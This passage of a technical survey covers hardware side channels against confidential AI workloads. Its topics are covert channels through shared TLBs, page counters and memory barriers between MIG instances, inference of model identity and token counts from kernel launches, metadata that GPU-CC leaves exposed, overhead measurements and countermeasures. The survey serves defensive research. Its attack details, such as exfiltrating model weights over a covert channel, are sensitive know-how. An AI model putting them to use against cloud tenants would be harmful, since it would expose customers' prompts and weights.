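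*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) tested this separation on an H100. A program in one instance filled every set in its share of the L2 cache while another instance read and wrote memory, launched kernels and called the GPU driver in various ways. Cached data was evicted only when a program destroyed its context, the GPU's counterpart of a process, which made the GPU flush the L2 cache in all instances. Programs usually destroy their context only as they exit, so an attacker would learn little from the flush.

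NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU* page recommends MIG for customers who share a GPU and need strong isolation. But some GPUs let several virtual machines take turns within one MIG instance. Those machines share the instance's compute units and caches, so a customer needs to know whether anyone else is using their instance.

### The shared address-translation cache

MIG did not originally divide the last-level translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Zhang, Allen and colleagues discovered this on NVIDIA's Ampere-generation A100 and A30 in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023). They changed entries in the GPU's page tables without clearing the TLBs, then checked whether a program used the new translation or the old one, which had to come from a TLB. By repeating this, they mapped all three TLB levels and found that every MIG instance shared the third.

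Researchers built a covert channel between GPU instances using the third-level TLB, which has two halves, each with a small buffer for recently evicted translations. The sender accesses enough pages to clear the first half's buffer to send a 0, or the second half's to send a 1. The receiver keeps reading pages whose translations should be in the two buffers. A read takes less than 850 cycles if the translation is still there and more than 1,250 if it is not.

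On an A100 rented from a commercial cloud, this channel carried 31 kilobits per second with about 0.2% errors. It carried 25 kilobits per second while the sender's instance was also training an image-recognition model. At 31 kilobits per second, malicious code hidden in a customer's machine-learning software could send out eight gigabytes of model weights in about 24 days.

The channel has little noise because ordinary programs rarely need the third level. The second-level TLB has 2,048 entries, each covering 16 pages of 2 megabytes, so it can hold translations for

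2,048 × 16 × 2 MB = 64 GB.

No instance had more than 40 gigabytes of memory. For the same reason, the TLB reveals little about a victim that isn't cooperating, except while the victim's software starts up. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues monitored the first 30 seconds of training and always identified which of six machine-learning frameworks the victim was using.

They also built a software defence that runs in a spare instance and floods the buffers when it detects suspicious activity. It did not slow a neighbour's training run, but it occupied an instance that the operator could otherwise rent out. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA says it has mitigated this leak on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

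### The PCIe link and the page counters

All MIG instances on a GPU share its PCIe link to the CPU, which *Veiled Pathways* exploited to get around the partitioning. Gu and colleagues note that other PCIe devices add noise to such attacks. The attacks also require the victim to move a lot of data over the link, for instance because it is training a model or its model does not fit in GPU memory. A model that fits and only answers prompts uses the link very little.

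On the GH200, MIG instances also share the counters that trigger page moves to the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found 256 of these counters, arranged like a cache in eight sets of 32. A sender in one instance can access enough memory to evict the counter for a receiver's page, which resets the count and delays the page's move. The receiver reads a delayed move as 1 and a prompt one as 0. This channel carried 8.5 kilobits per second with 1.5% errors, so a Hopper GPU can still leak between instances through these shared counters even though NVIDIA has dealt with the TLB leak.

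The researchers propose dividing the counters between instances and isolating the driver's work for each one. Separate drivers may not be enough, however, because another attack they cite, MIGraine, leaks information through page faults even when the instances belong to separate virtual GPUs.

### A memory barrier reaches every instance

The TLB, PCIe and counter attacks all use resources that MIG does not partition. *Behind Bars* found a leak in the L2 cache, which MIG does partition.

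A GPU may complete a thread's reads and writes in a different order from the program's. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes the thread's earlier reads and writes finish before later ones start. Without it, another thread might see that a "result ready" flag is set before it can see the result.

Gu and colleagues ran a kernel in one GPU instance and recorded its L2 cache requests with NVIDIA's profiler. The kernel only counted upwards. It
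 showed about 2,000 requests when the neighbouring instance was idle, but about 43,000 when a program there kept launching kernels. Nearly all the extra requests were memory barriers. The neighbour's ordinary reads and writes did not affect the count.

The researchers then had the neighbour execute barrier instructions directly. Barriers that applied to the whole GPU or the whole system increased the count, while barriers within a single block of threads did not. They attribute the increase to work that a wide barrier triggers in the L2 slices of every instance, and they say the driver issues such barriers whenever a program launches a kernel.

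The profiler usually requires special privileges, so the researchers looked for an effect on timing that any customer could measure. They found one in a sparsely documented load instruction called LD.STRONG.GPU, which appears to enforce stricter ordering than a normal load:

| Repeated activity in the neighbouring instance | L2 requests reported for the counting kernel | Slowdown of LD.STRONG.GPU |
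|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | – |
| Launching kernels | 43,000 | 0.7% |
| Freeing GPU memory | 39,000 | 0.7% |
| Filling GPU memory with a value | 35,000 | 0.5% |
| Copying memory | 32,000 | 0.5% |
| Creating and destroying contexts | 4,000 | Under 0.1% |

A slowdown of 0.7% is about 11 cycles on a load that takes nearly 1,600. Normal loads slowed down by a similar amount on average, but their times varied too much for reliable detection. The stricter load's times varied less, and the attacker can run thousands of these loads in parallel and average their times.

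The attack therefore works like this:

1. The attacker runs a kernel in its own instance that repeatedly times these loads.
2. The victim launches kernels in another instance, and each launch issues memory barriers.
3. The barriers affect the L2 slices of both instances, and the attacker's loads take slightly longer.
4. The attacker records how the delay changes over time. Frequent launches cause a larger delay than occasional ones.

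### How much information can the channel carry?

Gu and colleagues first tested the effect with a cooperating sender, which launched kernels to send a 1 and stayed idle to send a 0. Sending bits faster gave the receiver less time to measure each one, so more of them arrived wrong. To account for this, the researchers calculated the channel capacity, the highest rate at which the two sides could communicate reliably with ideal error correction:

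*C* = *R*(1 − *H*(*e*)).

Here *R* is the raw rate, *e* is the fraction of bits that arrive wrong, and *H* is the binary entropy function,

*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

*H*(*e*) is the share of the raw rate lost to errors. It is 0 if every bit arrives correctly and 1 if half are wrong, because the receiver then does no better than guessing.

Suppose the sender transmits 2 kilobits per second and 3% of the bits arrive wrong. Then *H*(0.03) ≈ 0.194, and the capacity is

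*C* = 2 × (1 − 0.194) ≈ 1.61 kilobits per second.

An error rate of 3% costs over 19% of the capacity because the receiver does not know which bits are wrong. If raising the rate to 3 kilobits per second pushed the errors up to 15%, the capacity would fall to about 1.17. (Both cases are illustrative.)

On the H100, the measured capacity peaked at 1.57 kilobits per second. At that rate, sending a 32-byte key takes about a sixth of a second, but sending eight gigabytes of weights would take well over a year. The TLB channel on the A100 was about 20 times faster.

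### What kernel launches reveal about a language model

A victim that is not cooperating with the attacker still launches kernels. During one inference, GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open language model, launched about 19,000 kernels, made 905 memory copies and freed memory once, so kernel launches make up most of what the attacker sees.

Gu and colleagues trained a classifier to identify language models from three-second traces. They recorded 300 traces for each of 20 models, with varying prompts, and the classifier's average F1 score was 94.28%. The models were all small, with at most about three billion parameters, and the classifier could only choose among those 20.

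The attacker counts tokens using the difference between prefill and decode. Prefill uses longer kernels, so the launches are further apart and delay the attacker's loads less. Decode launches many short kernels, which cause a stronger signal that lasts until the reply ends. With GPT-Neo, a 30-token reply took a little over 1.7 seconds to decode, or nearly 0.06 seconds per token. The attacker measured every 0.2 milliseconds, or well over 200 times per token, which helps explain why they could count individual tokens.

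| Victim's work | What the attacker inferred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of 20 language models | Which model | F1 94.28% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, replies of 30–100 tokens | Exact number of output tokens | 97.4% accuracy |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Prompt length, in steps of about 15 tokens | Over 90% accuracy |
| A small mixture-of-experts model | Which of 20 known prompts | F1 99% |
| Object detection in traffic-camera images | Light or heavy traffic | F1 83% |
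| Search through a social network | Which of five known networks | F1 98.4% |

Prompt length is harder to measure because the model processes the whole prompt at once, in a step called prefill. On Llama 3.2 1B, prefill was so short that prompt length was very difficult to infer. An attacker who knows the lengths of both the prompt and the reply can use them to guess the type of task. A long prompt with a short reply, for example, may be a request for a summary.

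The mixture-of-experts test comes closest to revealing content. All 20 prompts had the same number of tokens but gave the experts different amounts of work, which changed the launch pattern. The attacker had recorded every prompt in advance and only had to recognise which one the victim was using. This could confirm a suspicion that the victim used a particular prompt, but it does not recover an unknown one.

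### When the attack works less well

The length attack assumes a batch size of one, meaning the model handles one request at a time. If the model processes several requests together, the attacker may see when each reply ends but cannot tell which prompt it answers. Gu and colleagues expect MIG customers mostly to run small personal workloads, which commonly use a batch size of one. A service with many users would probably batch their requests, which would make it harder to spy on.

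Other tenants on the same GPU add noise because their kernel launches also issue barriers, and the attacker cannot tell whose barriers caused a delay. One additional tenant launching 1,000 kernels per second reduced the covert channel's capacity to 1.30 kilobits per second, and two launching 3,000 per second reduced it to 0.77. The researchers do not report how well the attacks on language models worked under this noise.

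The results also depended on the GPU's generation. The H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, launching a kernel did not issue the relevant barriers, and the attacks on language models failed, though the covert channel still worked. Hopper's version of MIG, which NVIDIA extended to support confidential computing, is therefore more exposed to this attack than the version it replaced.

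### Can MIG run with confidential computing?

NVIDIA's white paper on GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC) lists MIG as an official configuration, in which a confidential VM would get one instance instead of a whole GPU. Gu and colleagues could not test this configuration because NVIDIA had not released a driver that supported it.

Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) show that the August 2025 driver supported giving a confidential VM either one whole GPU or a group of eight Hopper GPUs. They did not list MIG among the supported modes. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a 2026 version of its software for Kubernetes, a system that manages applications across servers, require every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode and any VM that uses several GPUs to have all of the host's GPUs. These rules leave it unclear whether a newer driver can divide a single GPU between confidential VMs.

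A confidential VM with a whole GPU to itself has no neighbour in another MIG instance, so the attack, as demonstrated in *Behind Bars*, does not apply to it. The attack would become relevant if operators began renting out confidential instances of a shared GPU.

### NVIDIA's response and two countermeasures

Gu and colleagues reported the leak to NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report and asked them to keep it confidential for three months. It gave them no details of any planned fix for Hopper, but said that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger MIG isolation, which makes the signal harder to separate from noise. The researchers tested only Ampere and Hopper GPUs, so they did not measure how much this helps. They also informed AMD, whose MI300X has a similar partitioning feature that they could not test. AMD investigated and planned to advise customers to follow established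 practices against side channels.

For customers who cannot wait for new hardware, the researchers discuss two countermeasures. The first is to rent a second instance on the same GPU and have it issue memory barriers at random. This could mask the signal, since direct barriers slowed a neighbour's normal loads by up to 3.2%, compared with 0.6% for kernel launches, but the customer has to pay for an instance that does no useful work. The second is to put the extra barriers in the model's own program. This avoids the expense, but barriers slow their own instance far more than its neighbours.

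The second is to merge the model's many short kernels into fewer, longer ones, so the attacker would have fewer launches to observe. Developers already do this to improve performance, but it takes considerable work. It is especially difficult for software that depends on closed libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, whose short kernels customers cannot easily rewrite.

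## What does NVIDIA's confidential computing mode close, and what does it leave open?

GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC) stops the host from reading the GPU's memory and encrypts data sent between the CPU and the GPU. Its usual modes also give each customer whole GPUs, so no co-tenant can measure contention inside them. But GPU-CC does not hide when data moves. It also leaves prompts and encryption keys in the confidential VM, where attacks on the CPU can reach them.

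### How a prompt reaches the GPU

GPU-CC works only with a confidential VM, on a CPU that supports TDX or AMD's SEV. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) outlines the process. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs many details that NVIDIA has not published.

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. As the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware and turns on a firewall that keeps the host out of most control registers and nearly all of the device memory.
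2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU's firmware. Both sides derive separate keys from it for different parts of the GPU and for each direction of travel. An H100 uses 44 keys.
3. The VM attests the GPU. It requests a signed report with 64 measurements of the firmware and configuration, compares them with reference values from NVIDIA, and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificates. The signature traces back to a key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture. Programs can use the GPU only after these checks succeed.
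4. To send data, the VM encrypts it and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer. This is a region of ordinary memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all access.
5. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of device memory.
6. Results return the same way in reverse. When the VM shuts down, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory.

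The staging buffer is necessary because the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory. The host can copy everything in the buffer, but the prompts and weights there are encrypted. The encryption uses a new counter value for each message, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts. The host therefore cannot detect repeated data by matching ciphertexts, as it can in the memory of an SEV-SNP machine. If the host resends an old message, decryption fails because the receiver uses the next counter value.

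### Device memory is not encrypted

Data sits in GPU memory as plaintext. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that a firewall protects this memory instead of encryption, although *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the data there as encrypted.

*Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, by Yang, Sonji and Jog, attributes this design to the way high-end GPUs are built. Their memory chips are stacked in the same package as the processor, with connections so small that an attacker is unlikely to be able to tap them. This reasoning does not apply to the RTX Pro 6000, whose GDDR7 memory is in separate chips on the circuit board.

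If a malicious host has no physical access, a sound firewall protects device memory as well as encryption would. Encrypting that memory would not stop cache attacks, because the GPU has to decrypt data before computing on it.

### What Blackwell added

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic. In their multi-GPU mode, one VM gets all eight GPUs in a server and the switches that link them, so no other customer's traffic uses those links. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic.

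NVLink encryption also makes it possible to divide a server's GPUs among confidential VMs. Yin and Wang report that the operator of a B300 server can assign groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs to different VMs. They ran two such VMs at once, and each saw only its own two GPUs. However, attestation does not cover Fabric Manager, the host software that sets up the groups, so customers cannot verify it or the routes it programs into the switches. Encryption also does not by itself hide how much traffic a link carries, which is the kind of information NVBleed used on older GPUs.

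Blackwell hardware can also work without staging buffers. Under a standard called TDISP, a confidential VM can let a GPU access its private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe traffic. This should make transfers faster, but the CPU, firmware and drivers must all support it, and systems were not ready by mid-2026. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but NVIDIA's driver at the time still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

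### NVIDIA's claims about side channels

NVIDIA's white paper has a section called "Side-Channel Attacks", but it is about remote management rather than timing. Servers contain a small management computer that technicians can use to inspect and repair the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that GPU-CC blocks this computer's access to customers' data and lets it read only basic information about the GPU's health. The GPU also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging interface.

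GPU-CC disables performance counters because they could reveal what the GPU is doing. This should stop attacks that relied on counters, such as Leaky DNN and MoEcho. Developers can turn the counters back on in CC-DevTools mode, which keeps the encryption but is unsuitable for real users' data because it restores the leak.

The white paper does not discuss cache contention, the timing of kernel launches, or the size and timing of encrypted transfers. It lists "software attacks" as in scope but does not say whether they include any of these. It explicitly excludes only sophisticated physical attacks and attacks that make the service unavailable.

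GPU-CC restricts some timers. Asad and Grunseid found that CUDA's usual tool for timing GPU work can return negative durations in confidential mode, which they describe as a deliberate precaution against timing attacks. However, they could time their programs with another clock on the GPU.

Giving each tenant a whole GPU does more to stop attacks by co-tenants and avoids the memory-barrier leak between MIG instances. Attacks from another GPU in the same server may still work, since those GPUs can share host memory.

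### What the Blueprint researchers could inspect

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University studied an H100 attached to an SEV-SNP VM. Parts of NVIDIA's driver are open source, so the researchers added code to record each exchange with the GPU. They also replaced the encryption library with a modified copy to see which keys NVIDIA's closed software used, and matched their observations to NVIDIA's patents. They read the shared memory from the hypervisor to find out what a malicious host would see.

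The researchers could not inspect the GPU's firmware or the main CUDA software. This is a serious gap because CUDA handles prompts, weights and kernel launches, the data that matters most to an AI service. They identified the keys CUDA obtains but could only infer how it uses them, and they marked the security of this path as unknown.

The researchers also tested the firewall by reading the GPU's 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, about 8% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 reads did, or 0.02%. NVIDIA has not published what those registers contain, and the researchers ask it to explain why the host needs them.

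The clearest weakness was in the messages between the driver and the processor that manages the GPU. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but not the headers or queue positions. A host can therefore see when the driver sends commands, and can sometimes infer their type from the length in the header. It can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands.

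| What is exposed | What the researchers established | What remains a suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Command headers and queue positions | The host can read them in plain text | Changing them could disrupt the order of commands |
| Duration of small transfers to and from the management processor | 4,096-byte transfers took longer than those of 8–256 bytes | A host could use the difference to infer sizes |
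| A pointer that moves when the GPU records a memory fault | The host can read it | Little risk, because faults are rare |
| Setup commands for moving memory pages | Signed, but queue positions and completion signals are unprotected | A host might redirect the queue, though signatures should block altered commands |
| Commands that wipe freed memory | Signed but not encrypted | A host could fake the signal that wiping has finished |
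| CUDA data and kernel launches | The keys that CUDA obtains | Everything about how well CUDA protects them |

None of these findings demonstrates the theft of prompts or weights. Gu and colleagues showed that metadata leaks, but did not use it to identify a model or measure a reply. They recommend encrypting the metadata and making transfer times less informative. They disclosed their findings to NVIDIA's security team but do not report a response.

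### What could a host learn from encrypted traffic?

During decode, the GPU returns the new tokens to the CPU after each step. With 128 requests running at once, Yin and Wang found that this took about 512 bytes per step, or 4 bytes per request. If a host could recognise these transfers in the staging buffer, it could count them to estimate the length of a reply, and it might infer from their size how many requests are running. This attack is plausible but has not been demonstrated, and it would be harder if the software padded or combined its transfers.

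The host may also see when the VM sends requests to the GPU. Yang and colleagues explain that under TDX, the driver's requests pass through the TDX Module to the hypervisor. The memory-barrier attack on MIG identified models and counted tokens from a much weaker signal of kernel launches. A host that could observe launches directly might do at least as well, but none of the studies discussed here tested this on GPU-CC.

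Forough and colleagues note that nobody has systematically studied side channels from a language model's attention patterns or KV cache inside a TEE.

### Why the GPU depends on the CPU's TEE

As the tokenizer attack showed, a host can recover a prompt from the confidential VM before the GPU receives it.

The VM also holds the keys for the GPU. Current systems encrypt and decrypt PCIe traffic in software on the CPU, which Asad and Grunseid confirmed by recording the VM's encryption library as it decrypted about 8 gigabytes of data from the GPU. The keys therefore have to be in the VM's memory and, at times, in the CPU's registers. The host can record the ciphertext in the staging buffer, so an attack that steals the matching 32-byte key could expose everything that passed through that channel in one direction. *SKYFALL* read saved registers from SEV-SNP VMs but did not try to steal a GPU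 key.

The driver is another reason, because it runs in the VM with full power to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that an attacker who takes over the VM defeats the GPU's protection too. An attacker with only limited access could still run programs on the victim's GPU, which makes the attacks between GPU users relevant again.

Attestation has the same dependency. A genuine GPU report is of little use if the CPU's report is false, and *πCreds* (2026) notes that physical attacks have made forged CPU reports practical.

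### Why do measurements of the cost differ?

Estimates published in 2026 of how much GPU-CC slows performance range from about 1% to more than a doubling of the delay between tokens. They differ mainly because the researchers used different software and workloads. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) summarise the common finding as "GPU math is free". The slowdown comes from moving data across the encrypted links.

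Yin and Wang tested a B300 in confidential computing mode and found that it multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of normal speed. But the rate for sending data to the GPU through a single program context fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Small transfers slow down more because every transfer needs the same setup time, whatever its size.

| Study | Hardware and software | Cost of confidential mode |
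|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, SGLang adapted for GPU-CC | 1.5% or about 3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | 34–39% of throughput |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, mostly standard vLLM | 13–27% of throughput |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200, standard vLLM | About 30% to over 100% more time between tokens |
| Verma and Drean | B300, TensorRT-LLM adapted for GPU-CC | As little as 1% more time between tokens |

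SGLang and TensorRT-LLM are model servers like vLLM. Normally, they start copying the newest tokens from the GPU and prepare the next decode step while the copy runs. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program, leaving the GPU idle. Adapted versions run the copy in a separate worker thread so the main program can continue.

Changing one setting also helps. Yin and Wang ran a 27-billion-parameter model that produced 4,522 tokens per second in ordinary mode and 3,550 in confidential mode. When they turned off vLLM's attempt to overlap copying with other work, confidential throughput rose to 4,104. The setting recovered

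(4,104 − 3,550) / (4,522 − 3,550) ≈ 57%

of the loss. This is an odd result by normal standards, because the feature they turned off exists to make vLLM faster.

The number of GPU kernel launches matters too. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra time for each command that the CPU sends to a B200. In one vLLM test, a decode step involved about 185 commands, so the predicted delay was

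185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms.

The measured time increased by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. CUDA graphs reduce this overhead by recording a sequence of kernels that the CPU can launch with a single command. In a synthetic test, using one graph for the whole step cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

The two teams disagree about what slows vLLM down most. Yin and Wang ruled out kernel launches in their test and traced nearly all the lost time to small copies that allocated new memory each time. They used a different model and server from the other team, so each explanation could be right for its own setup. Many of Yin and Wang's B300 results come from single runs, which can show large losses but not differences of a few per cent.

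The performance loss depends on the workload, even on the same machine. On Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU setup, it was 14.4% for 256-token replies but only 1.1% for 2,048-token replies. The GPUs exchange a lot of data over encrypted NVLink during prefill, and a longer reply spreads that overhead over more tokens. Using fewer GPUs can also reduce the loss because less data passes between them.

Some of the disagreement arises because the same slowdown is a larger percentage when measured as added delay than as lost throughput. A step that takes 50% longer reduces throughput by 33%, and doubling the delay between tokens halves throughput.

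Training has a higher overhead because GPUs exchange data constantly. Asad and Grunseid report an overhead of 10–13% for most of their eight-GPU runs, while Verma and Drean lost 18–32% of throughput. Loading a model can also be slow. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model on a B300 with standard software, but 8.4 seconds after they prepared several parallel encrypted channels in advance.

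All three teams work for companies in the confidential computing business and have an interest in showing that the overhead is manageable, which makes their reports of large performance losses with standard software more convincing. NVIDIA describes the overhead in its own B300 tests as "minimal", but those tests used software it had helped to optimise, so a customer with an unmodified server should not expect the same result.

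### AMD GPUs and Google TPUs

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls NVIDIA's system the most mature TEE platform aimed at AI. The comparison of Google's TPU platform with a typical TEE comes from Google. AMD's CPUs offer SEV-TIO, which lets a confidential VM give a trusted device direct access to its private memory. A GPU must support the matching protocol to use SEV-TIO, so the CPU feature alone does not make an AMD GPU confidential.

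## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

NVIDIA's confidential mode leaves the CPU's side channels open, so a confidential AI service needs further defences. Some stop instructions that the CPU later cancels from accessing secrets, and others keep untrusted software off the hardware the victim is using. Developers can also rewrite a program so that its memory accesses don't depend on its secrets. Restricting performance counters, making timers coarser and adding noise make any remaining signal harder to read.

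Defences in the host's software can protect one customer from another, but a malicious host can skip them. Protection against the host has to come from the processor, trusted firmware such as the TDX Module, or code inside the confidential VM.

### Barriers, flushes and new chips

A speculation barrier is an instruction that makes the core wait until earlier instructions have finished. In the Spectre example with a 16-entry array, a barrier between the length check and the read would stop the core from reading position 1,000 before it knew the array's length. Programmers can often use a method that slows the program less: calculating the position so that any out-of-range value becomes zero. Both methods work against a host as well as a co-tenant because the protection is in the victim's own code, but they protect only the places where a programmer or compiler has put them.

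A barrier slows a program because the core must wait instead of working ahead. A few barriers make little difference, but fixing Load Value Injection caused a much larger slowdown because almost any load in an SGX enclave could be vulnerable. Van Bulck and colleagues reported that protecting all of these loads made enclave computations 2 to 19 times slower.

Flushing clears old predictions or leftover data when a core switches between programs, which stops attacks that depend on what the previous program left behind. It does not stop Training Solo, in which the kernel trains its own predictor, or an attacker running at the same time on the core's other SMT thread.

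Flushes also have to cover every kind of switch. The Linux kernel documentation's *Cross-Thread Return Address Predictions* page explains that on AMD's Family 17h processors, an SMT thread could use the return predictions left by its sibling thread when the sibling went idle. Linux overwrote these predictions when it switched a thread to its idle task, but KVM could let a guest idle a thread without returning to the host, skipping this step.

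The slowdown from microcode fixes varies widely. Rüegge and colleagues measured a slowdown of up to 2.7% on one processor generation from Intel's fix for Branch Privilege Injection. Intel warned that its fix for Downfall could slow some workloads by up to 50%, because it affects the gather instruction, which some programs use heavily.

New chips can avoid most of these drawbacks, but customers have to wait for them and trust the manufacturer's analysis, which can be wrong, as AMD's was about Zen 5. A chip with no transient-execution leaks would still let a host trace page faults and cache use.

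### Keeping other software off the core

Turning SMT off prevents an attacker from running on the victim's core at the same time as the victim, which stops the two-thread versions of data sampling attacks such as RIDL. Each core then runs one thread instead of two, but it usually loses less than half its throughput because the remaining thread has the whole core to itself.

Core scheduling reduces performance less than disabling SMT. The host leaves SMT on but lets two threads share a core only if they belong to the same customer. This protects against co-tenants, but a malicious host can put its own program on the second thread.

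*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack in which the host tampers with a confidential VM instead of spying on it. The host flips an undocumented configuration bit on one thread of an AMD core, which shifts the stack pointer of the VM running on the other thread. A program uses the stack pointer to find its local data and the addresses to which functions return. The researchers used the shift to corrupt an RSA signature, then calculated the private key by comparing the corrupted signature with a correct one for the same message. They also logged in to a confidential VM over SSH without a password in seven out of ten attempts. They recommended turning SMT off until AMD fixed the flaw.

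Renting a whole machine removes every co-tenant, including those on other cores, so no neighbour can use CrossTalk or Prime+Probe on the last-level cache. It doesn't protect against the host, and may make the host's attacks easier, because an otherwise idle machine produces less measurement noise.

A customer can also rent a whole GPU, but pays for the unused capacity, which is substantial if the model would have fitted into one of seven MIG instances. Keeping other customers out of the server's main memory as well requires renting the whole server.

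### Why a guest cannot take the host's word about SMT

A guest sees only the virtual processors that the host presents. The host could report one thread per core while running a spying program on a core's second thread. The guest cannot reliably check this from inside, so it needs evidence from the hardware.

According to the IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), AMD's attestation report includes the VM's policy, which has a flag for whether simultaneous multithreading (SMT) is allowed. A customer who forbids SMT needs a machine with it switched off, so every other customer on that machine loses it too.

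AMD's SMT Protection feature applies to individual VMs. The processor runs a protected VM only while the core's other thread is idle, and the attestation report shows whether the feature is on. A malicious host can refuse to run the VM, but it cannot secretly use the second thread while the VM is running.

This has been difficult to support on Linux hosts. A trial patch from 2025, *KVM: SEV: Add support for SMT Protection*, used core scheduling to keep other programs off the second thread. Linux still ran short maintenance tasks there, and the processor stopped the VM each time. Guests stalled within minutes of booting. The developer tried two other approaches without success and asked whether Linux should support the feature at all. *StackWarp* reported in January 2026 that the standard version of KVM still did not support it.

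In March 2026, AMD (2026) published the specification for Enhanced SMT Protection, which lets the second thread run another virtual processor of the same VM. This wastes less of the core, but the two threads have to enter and leave the VM together, so an interruption to one also stops the other.

Attestation can prove only settings that the hardware or trusted firmware enforces and reports. It cannot prove that the host uses core scheduling or that a dedicated machine has no other customers. Even if the core's second hardware thread is idle, the host can still pause the VM and examine the cache.

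### A tokenizer that hides its lookups

Constant-time and data-oblivious code work even against a malicious host because they change what there is to observe, though neither stops a Meltdown-class attack.

The simplest data-oblivious lookup reads every entry in the table and keeps the one it wants. For Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, with an assumed 64 bytes per entry, each lookup would read

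128,256 × 64 bytes ≈ 8.2 megabytes.

A thousand lookups would read 8.2 gigabytes. At an assumed 10 gigabytes per second, this would take about 0.8 seconds, long enough for a user to notice.

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) reads much less. One common design, Path ORAM, stores the records in a tree and assigns each one to a random leaf:

1. The program finds out which leaf the record belongs to.
2. It reads all the records on the path from the top of the tree to that leaf. The wanted record is somewhere among them.
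3. It assigns the record to a new random leaf.
4. It encrypts the records again and writes the path back, moving records towards their leaves where there is room.

A tree with 131,072 leaves has more leaves than there are tokens in Llama 3.2's vocabulary, yet each path has only 18 nodes. If a prompt contains "Hello" twice, the two lookups follow unrelated random paths. The program also has to hide its list of which record belongs to which leaf, for example by storing it in a smaller ORAM.

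Hornetz and colleagues put Llama 3.2's vocabulary into an existing data-oblivious map, a structure that finds an entry by its text without revealing which one. They timed lookups on a desktop Intel processor, using 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles. The lookups were 52.52 to 369.15 times slower than in an ordinary hash table, but each token took only microseconds.

The added delay for a prompt of *n* tokens is

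*n* × *t* × (1 − 1/*s*),

where *t* is the time per token with the oblivious map and *s* is the slowdown. Even at the lowest slowdown, 1 − 1/52.52 ≈ 0.98, so nearly all of *t* is extra time. The researchers give *t* only as being on the order of microseconds. For a 1,000-token prompt, the delay would be:

| Time per token with the oblivious map | Added delay at 52.52 times slower | Added delay at 369.15 times slower |
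|---|---|---|
| 1 µs | 0.98 ms | 1.00 ms |
| 10 µs | 9.8 ms | 9.97 ms |

By comparison, one decode step took 4.51 milliseconds in Asad and Grunseid's test of vLLM in ordinary mode, so the user would wait about as long as it takes to generate one or two more tokens. A slowdown of several hundred times hardly matters here because the original lookup was so fast.

A complete tokenizer could take longer, because it looks up many pieces it does not use. In the "dlroW olleH" example, llama.cpp made about 70 lookups for a 10-token prompt. At the same ratio, a 1,000-token prompt would need about 7,000 lookups. If each lookup took 1 to 10 microseconds, the total would be 7 to 70 milliseconds, which is still tolerable for a chatbot.

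The map also needs keys of a fixed size, so the developer must choose a maximum token length. Llama 3.2's longest token takes 128 bytes. A limit of 32 bytes excludes 3,976 tokens, but these make up 0.0018% of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia text. With a limit of 8 bytes, the excluded tokens make up 10.06% of the text's tokens. Shorter keys save memory but had a higher relative slowdown, because the program needed more lookups and had to merge the results.

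Hornetz and colleagues measured the map's speed but did not repeat their attack on a tokenizer that used it. They left the design of a full oblivious tokenizer to future work. Even when each lookup is hidden, the number of lookups remains visible, which indicates the prompt's length and may reveal something about its wording. The code that merges pieces into tokens also has to be data-oblivious, as does any other CPU code that handles the text.

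An alternative with lower overhead is to make the hash function random and secret, so the attacker does not know which bucket each word belongs to. Hornetz and colleagues do not consider this a complete solution, because the attacker might recover the secret or find an attack that does not need it.

Even ORAM can leak on AMD processors that expose ciphertext. In their SNPeek tests, Zhang and colleagues traced part of the leak in Signal's ORAM to records whose value was zero, because the ciphertext stayed the same only when such a record was written back. A data-oblivious tokenizer on SEV-SNP should therefore also use the Zen 5 option that hides ciphertext.

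### Making the signal harder to read

Zen 5's ciphertext hiding and virtualised performance counters do not hide page faults or cache use. For those two signals, AMD advises developers to use constant-time algorithms and avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* gives similar advice about cache and memory-bandwidth monitors. But constant-time code cannot hide when a user presses a key, so it would not stop the keystroke attack that used those monitors.

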